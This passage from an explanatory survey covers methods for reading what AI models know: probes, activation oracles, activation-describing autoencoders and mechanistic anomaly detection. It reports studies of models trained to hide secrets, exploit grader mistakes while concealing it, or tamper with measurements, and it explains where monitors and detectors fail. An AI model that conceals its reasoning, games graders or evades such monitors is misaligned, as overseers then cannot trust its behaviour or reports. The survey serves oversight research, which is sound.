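All these probes needed some questions with known answers. Mallen and colleagues also tested two methods designed to work without them. One looks for a feature that gives a statement and its negation probabilities that add up to 1, as a measure of truth should. Both methods recovered 54 per cent of the gap when the researchers fitted them to Alice's easy questions. When the researchers fitted them to all the questions, as they would have to if nobody knew which answers to trust, the figures fell to 15 and 36 per cent. The researchers still had to use correct answers to determine which end of the scale meant "true".

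### Putting activations into words

A probe answers only one question, chosen in advance. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained language models to answer any question about another model's activations, which makes them reporters in the sense of the vault example. They recorded a model's activations as it read a text, added them to the oracle's own activations at a few placeholder tokens, and followed these with a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" They trained the oracle on about a million examples with known answers. Some were questions about instructions the model had received, some were yes-or-no questions about the text, and many required the oracle to give the words just before or after the recorded passage.

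They then tried the oracles on models from *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025), which were trained to use a piece of knowledge while denying that they had it. One kind hints at a secret word without ever writing it. The oracle named the word 21 per cent of the time, against 4 per cent for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. For models that follow a hidden instruction, the figures were 59 and 52 per cent.

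Cywiński and colleagues got their best results in every setting without examining the model's internals, by having it continue a text they had begun. The oracles matched or beat the best methods of this kind on two of the three types of secret. These models could evidently put their secrets into words, so the tests provide little evidence about habits that a model could not describe.

Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) found in *Current activation oracles are hard to use* that 49.4 per cent of an oracle's answers about a model's reasoning were vague. They also suspected that many of its correct answers came from *text inversion*, in which the oracle reconstructs the text from the activations and answers as any reader of it would. An oracle can do this if it has learned to guess neighbouring words.

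To test this, they gave a model pairs of problems, one complete and one missing a necessary fact, and collected 54 phrases that could appear in its reasoning about either, such as "No, because it's a". The words were the same in both cases, but the activations differed. For 53 of the 54 phrases, the oracle gave the same answer for both problems. It never correctly identified what was missing, and it reported missing information 59 per cent of the time when nothing was missing.

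An oracle may also answer from its own knowledge. Jakkli and colleagues asked one whether a Chinese model was hiding information about Tiananmen Square, and it answered yes. But the oracle was a fine-tuned copy of the same model, so it already knew about Tiananmen, and it sometimes revealed more when they gave it no activations. In another test, the oracle did seem to read the internal state. When the researchers pushed a model's activations slightly towards the concept of pirates, the oracle detected the change before it showed in the model's text.

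Better training has reduced some of these problems. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, trained oracles on questions about what a model would write next, chosen to be hard to answer from the text so far. With this and other changes, a score for avoiding false claims rose from 69 to 85 per cent. They also found that one earlier test had underestimated the original oracle. It answered "No" so often that its accuracy at detecting flattery was 50 per cent, but its relative confidence in "Yes" and "No" separated the cases with an AUROC of 0.83.

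Overseers can also ask an oracle the same question several times. On the secret-word test, a single answer was right 46.6 per cent of the time. When Bauer and colleagues accepted an answer only if at least eight out of ten agreed, 94.3 per cent of the accepted answers were right, but only 19.4 per cent of cases reached that level of agreement. This filter can't remove a mistake that the oracle makes every time. The oracles they trained for one narrow task matched simple probes but never clearly beat them, so an oracle's main advantage may be that overseers can ask it new questions.

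### When nobody knows the right answer

An oracle's trainers need to know what some activations contain. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, removed most of this requirement by training two models together. One describes an activation *h* in words, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. If the rebuilt version is *ĥ* and the average activation is *h̄*, their success is

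$$1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h-\bar h\rVert^2}$$

This score is 0 if the second model always outputs the average activation and 1 if it rebuilds every activation perfectly. The trained pairs scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

A description can help rebuild an activation even if it is partly false. For a text about Korean history, one description mentioned a chronicle that the text never named. The researchers found that general themes were more reliable than details, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. They could establish this only for claims about the text, which they could check by reading it. Nobody can check a claim about what the model believes in the same way.

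The researchers faced this problem when they wanted to know whether Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested, so they changed things that ought to affect its suspicion and checked whether the descriptions changed too. The descriptions mentioned testing more often in real tests than in ordinary use, and tended to mention it less when the researchers made the tests more realistic. The method flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, and both were conversations about designing tests. It flagged more than 5 per cent of responses in 10 of 16 tests, including 7 in which the model never voiced suspicion.

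These results show that the measure moves in the right direction, but not how strongly the model suspects a test. In a scenario about blackmail, the method found less suspicion than the model openly expressed, apparently because it sampled only 50 tokens from each long response. A description could also mention testing because the text looks like a test, whether or not the model suspects one.

The researchers had better evidence about a belief they could edit. They asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, with instructions that also indicated a reward for even ones. It nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the descriptions of its activations did. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in those descriptions, reconstructed the activations from the old and new versions, and added the difference between the two reconstructions to the model's own activations.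 The model then gave odd numbers much more often. The edit changed only that word, so it probably worked by changing the model's belief about the consequence of giving an even number.

In a further test, AI agents investigated a model that had learned to exploit its graders' mistakes. The model was first trained on invented documents describing 52 such mistakes. Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning then taught it to exploit 47 of them and hide that it was doing so. Even without access to its training data, agents that could read the descriptions sometimes discovered that the model knew it was exploiting the graders. This is close to a habit learned from reward, but the documents had described the mistakes before the model learned to exploit them, so it already had words for what it was doing.

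### Flagging unusual reasons

*Mechanistic anomaly detection* compares a model's internal activity with its activity in cases the overseers trust, and raises an alarm if the two differ too much. It doesn't try to find out what the model knows. The grid's overseers could record the policy's activations on days when engineers had inspected both the line and the meter. If the policy later lowered the load while its activations looked very different, they could investigate before relying on it. They could do this even if neither they nor a reporter had a concept of a faulty meter.

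A common measure of difference is the Mahalanobis distance. If trusted cases have average activations μ and a covariance matrix Σ, which records how the activations vary together, a new case *x* has the distance

$$d(x)=\sqrt{(x-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}$$

Suppose two units each have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and usually rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.9. If both are at 2, their Mahalanobis distance from the average is about 2.1. If one is at 2 and the other at −2, the distance is about 8.9, because the two units rarely differ this much, even though neither value is unusual by itself.

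This could help to catch *measurement tampering*, in which a system makes the measurements look good without achieving what they are supposed to measure. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduces four datasets for testing detectors. One consists of short computer programs in which a robber may remove a diamond from a vault and three checks report whether it is there. Sometimes all three report a diamond only because other code has interfered with them. A language model learns to predict the checks' results, and a detector must then use that model to distinguish these cases from those where the diamond is really there, without being told the answer for any case where tampering is possible.

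One of their detectors relies on the fact that tampering often succeeds only in part. If one check shows a diamond and another doesn't, something has probably interfered. The researchers trained a probe to distinguish such cases from trusted ones, then applied it to cases where all the checks agreed. It worked best on stories about an AI system that might deceive its auditors, though far from perfectly. On the vault programs, four methods beat the simple alternatives, but the paper gives conflicting accounts of how close they came to a probe trained on the true answers. No method helped much in judging whether code that passed its tests was really correct. The researchers wrote or generated all the examples instead of training a system to tamper. Every method also started from a model that predicts measurements, which a policy need not do.

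Mallen and colleagues tested anomaly detection on their Alice and Bob models, and their detectors distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average AUROC of about 0.95. But the detectors may only have detected that the name wasn't Alice. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) replaced each name with a set of 16 and tested with names that were not in the detectors' training data. This made detection harder on most tasks. The table gives average AUROCs over all their detectors.

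| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Multiplication | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Is the city's population above 30,000? | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Is the review favourable? | 0.49 | 0.53 |

Llama did answer the last two kinds of question differently for the two groups of names, so there was a difference to detect. The population task was unusually hard, though, because nearly all the right answers changed from "yes" in the trusted questions to "no" in the test. No detector worked well across both models and all tasks.

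Some detectors worked even when both groups of names called for the same answer. One scored 0.84 on these questions with Mistral, compared with 0.81 on questions where the answers differed. Overseers want this from the method because an action can look right and still have the wrong cause. But the result also suggests that the detector may have responded to which group a name belonged to, rather than to the faulty rule that came with it.

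A newer method measures whether two inputs depend on the same parameters. Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, make many slight random changes to a model's parameters *w* and record the resulting error on each input. Inputs that rely on the same mechanism should get better and worse together. For a new input *x* and trusted cases *z*, the usual score is the average correlation

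$$\operatorname{mean}_{z}\;\operatorname{Corr}_{w}\big[\ell(z;w),\;\ell(x,\hat y;w)\big]$$

where ℓ is the error and *ŷ* is the model's original answer to *x*, so nobody needs to know the right one. A low score means that the trusted cases don't account for what the model did. The method reached an AUROC of at least 0.98 on language models with several kinds of planted trigger, including models whose makers had disguised the activations. It hasn't shown that it can find a bad reason that developed without anyone planting it.

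Even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms. One with an AUROC of 0.95 might catch 88 per cent of anomalous cases and wrongly flag 12 per cent of normal ones. If 100 out of 100,000 actions are anomalous, it will raise 88 correct alarms and about 12,000 false ones.

Anomaly detection also depends on the trusted cases being free of the problem. If the grid's meter misread on hot afternoons throughout training and the trusted set includes such afternoons, exploiting the error will look normal. A detector cannot tell the thief's visit from the cleaner's if the vault policy's internal state is the same for both.

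### Making the knowledge explicit

Overseers could instead extract a world model from a policy's choices, as Richens and colleagues did. This takes thousands of choices even in their 20-state environment. An electricity grid with just 30 switches has more than a billion states, and over 10¹⁸ pairs of states that a transition might connect. Engineers could reduce the work by treating distant parts of the grid separately, but they would have to assume that those parts don't affect each other.

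The policy may also not act on the extracted model. Researchers could test this by disabling part of the policy's network and extracting the model again. If a single internal state represents a locked door, disabling it should change every recovered probability that depends on the door and leave the others the same. If the probabilities change haphazardly, the model was probably only a summary of many separate responses.

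Developers could also build a policy that plans with an explicit model, so that nobody has to extract one. This guarantees that the policy uses a model, but not that the model contains what overseers care about. A model trained only to predict reward could represent a vault with a diamond and a vault with a convincing photograph of one in the same way.

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio and colleagues (2025) propose building a "Scientist AI", a predictor that would explain observations and answer questions without pursuing goals in the world. To keep it from becoming an agent, they suggest using a training objective that doesn't depend on its interactions with the world, or allowing only questions about hypothetical situations. It could check another system's actions. In the vault, it might predict that covering the lens would leave a diamond on the screen but none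 on the pedestal.

A separate predictor could forecast what would happen to the diamond even if the policy represented nothing about diamonds, which no method of reading the policy could do. But somebody would have to train and run a second system that understood the vault at least as well as the policy exploited it. For example, the policy might discover by trial and error that a photograph fools the camera, while the predictor had never encountered a covered lens. A predictor trained only on camera images would also need its own reporter, as in the original problem of eliciting latent knowledge. Even with a correct prediction about the diamond, the overseers would not know why the policy moved the arm.

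### What a readout must deliver

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) argues that interpreting AI systems should include finding their *propositional attitudes*, such as believing that a door is locked, wanting it to be locked, or thinking it 70 per cent likely to be locked. He challenges researchers to build *thought logging* systems, which would record all of an AI system's relevant attitudes over time.

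By this standard, detecting "locked door" with a probe is not enough, because the robot might believe that the door is locked, want to lock it, or be working out what it would do if it were locked. An experimenter could tell these apart by letting the robot see that the door is open. The robot should then stop believing that the door is locked if it did before, but it should move towards the door if it wants to lock it.

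The probes on Bob's questions identify a complete proposition, that a certain answer is true, but the model does not act on that proposition there, so it is doubtful whether the model believes it at that moment. The edited descriptions come closer to what Chalmers asks for, because they identify both a proposition, that even numbers earn a reward, and a state that affected the model's choice roughly as a belief would.

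Degrees of belief are harder to read. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that if their method flags 20 per cent of responses, it does not follow that the model thinks a test is 20 per cent likely. Anomaly detection does not identify a proposition, so an alarm gives a reason to investigate but does not show what the system knows.

### Using these methods on policies trained only by reward

Researchers have used probes on policies trained only by reward, including the blind navigators and the Sokoban networks. Karvonen's oracles, Fraser-Taliente's descriptions and the tests with secrets all involved language models. Roger, Mallen and Johnston also used language models, and Lyons Keenan used both language models and image classifiers. Richens and colleagues tested their extraction procedure on agents that had learned an explicit model. The Scientist AI is a proposal.

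Anomaly detection should be the easiest of the newer methods to transfer. The method of Lyons Keenan and colleagues needs only a small set of trusted cases and a network whose error changes smoothly with its parameters, and a steering network can meet both conditions. Experiments would have to show whether the method works as well on continuous movements as on words and labels.

Descriptions in words are harder to transfer to a steering network, because the model that writes them starts as a copy of the model it describes, and a copy of a steering network can't write. Developers could attach a separate language model and use a simulator to teach it which activations go with locked doors, but it would then be much like a set of probes that answers in sentences. Training it only to help rebuild the activations would avoid the need for labels, but its words wouldn't have to describe the building.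 The model that writes the descriptions and the model that rebuilds activations from them might both use "cat" for a locked door and still rebuild every activation perfectly. In early experiments without a first stage of training on summaries of text, some of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' models produced garbled descriptions even as the rebuilt activations improved.
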